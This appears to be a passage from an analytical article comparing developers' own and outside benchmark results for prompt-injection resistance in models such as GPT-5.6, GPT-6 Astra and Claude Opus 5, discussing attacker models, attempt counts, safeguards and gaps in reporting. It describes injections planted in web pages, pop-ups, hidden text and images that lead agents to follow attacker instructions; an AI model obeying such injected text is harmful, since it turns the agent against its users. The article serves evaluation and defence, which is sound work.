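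OpenAI has used earlier versions of the attacker GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.3, and GPT-Red itself in training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of that model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The test environments were new, but the same attacker had generated the training attacks. OpenAI reports no rise in over-refusal but publishes no figures for it. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention images or say whether other safeguards were on.

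### An outside test gives a different ranking

The security firm Gray Swan has a benchmark of indirect prompt injections from contests held in early 2026. It covers agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The next table compares Gray Swan's results for the three versions of GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's. The OpenAI figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the Gray Swan figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

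| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, average success per attempt | Gray Swan, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

OpenAI's figures and the outside attacks rank the three models in opposite orders. A customer who had only OpenAI's figures would choose Luna as the safest, although outside attacks worked on it more than twice as often as on Sol. The different attempt counts could change the order a little, but probably not reverse it. More likely, all three learned to resist OpenAI's attacker, but what the less capable versions learned helped them less against other attacks.

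Sol also scored almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which scored 20.8%, so the final version of GPT-Red had little visible effect on this outside test. This may be partly because earlier versions of GPT-Red had already contributed to GPT-5.5's training.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvement on both kinds of test. Average attack success in the internal indirect tests fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for its successor, Astra, an eighteenfold reduction. On 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold reduction. Converting the Gray Swan rates to single attempts, as if attempts were independent, still gives a reduction of only three and a half times. The internal tests therefore seem to overstate how much protection carries over to attacks from outside contests, but a threefold reduction against those attacks is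 still a substantial gain.

Other safeguards were on when Gray Swan tested Astra. OpenAI doesn't state whether they were on for Sol, or whether the training data included attacks from earlier Gray Swan contests. OpenAI tested jailbreaks with attackers that had produced no training examples, but it describes no such test for injection. The contests ended months before Astra's release, so the Gray Swan test also used fixed attacks, and its 15 attempts all came from an existing set.

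Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Sol scored 27.0% in OpenAI's report and 20.0% in Anthropic's, so the two companies evidently ran different versions of the model or the test. The scores therefore don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. When each developer publishes its own run, an outside benchmark only partly substitutes for independent replication.

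### More attempts and more safeguards

Anthropic described its training for browser agents in November 2025. The company places prompt injections in simulated web pages and uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. Anthropic then tested the agent with an attacker that combines techniques known to work and gets 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 by itself, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

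These figures separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the model, but they don't isolate the effect of attack training, because Anthropic gives no result for Opus 4.5 without it. Two older models, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both let through 13.8% of attacks, so a newer model wasn't always more resistant. The improved safeguards include classifiers that look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes training such classifiers to scan each page before Claude acts, along with a separate check on actions before they run. Some of the protection credited to safeguards therefore also comes from training a model other than Claude.

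The 1.4% is the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once. Each result is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attacks. If every environment received all 100 attacks, there were only about 22 to 32 environments, and the successes could have been spread across most of them or concentrated in one.

In Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate within 100 would be 99%. Some scenarios must therefore resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly, and an attacker will look for the weak ones.

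Attack success also depends on the kind of agent. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards. Against an agent operating a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and within 200 attempts the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios, in which case attacks succeeded in three fewer scenarios with safeguards.

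Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. With 129 independent scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios in which the same kind of attack would succeed is about 2.3%. Even so, "solved" is too strong, because AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups defeated a guard that had caught every attack on four earlier benchmarks.

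### Screenshots and specialised fields

The developers' accounts leave large gaps in the details that a hospital would need.

| Test | Text or screenshots? | Attempts | Other safeguards | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, adaptive | Text | Thousands of queries per search | Off | A tool, but not the search methods |
| Atlas | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No test results published |
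| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | Not stated | 100 per environment | Tested on and off | Combinations of known techniques |
| GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Environments, but not the attacker |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | Not stated | Up to 15 | On for Astra | Outside attacks, with any overlap with training not stated |

None of the five gives a separate result for screenshots. Browser and computer-use agents often work from images of the screen, so some of the attacks probably reached them as images, but an agent may also receive the page's text. OpenAI tests Astra on pictures combined with harmful requests, but that test measures refusals rather than resistance to injection.

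Outsiders can't fill these gaps by rerunning the tests, because the companies keep most of their attacks and the models that write them private. This is reasonable, since publishing GPT-Red would give attackers a powerful tool. The companies also differ in how much they publish about injection. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 covered it for four kinds of agent and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 for one, while Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. The detailed account of Gemini's training therefore describes a model that Google has since replaced.

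A hospital that uses one of these agents to answer email or book appointments would probably benefit from this training, because the tests include similar tasks. The benefit is less clear for an agent that reads X-rays, because OpenAI tests Astra's answers to health questions but not while someone is trying to mislead it through a scan or a patient's record. None of these tests involves a car's camera or a robot arm. The hospital could put forged notices into a copy of its records system and count how many attempts it takes before one works, first with the safeguards off and then with them on.
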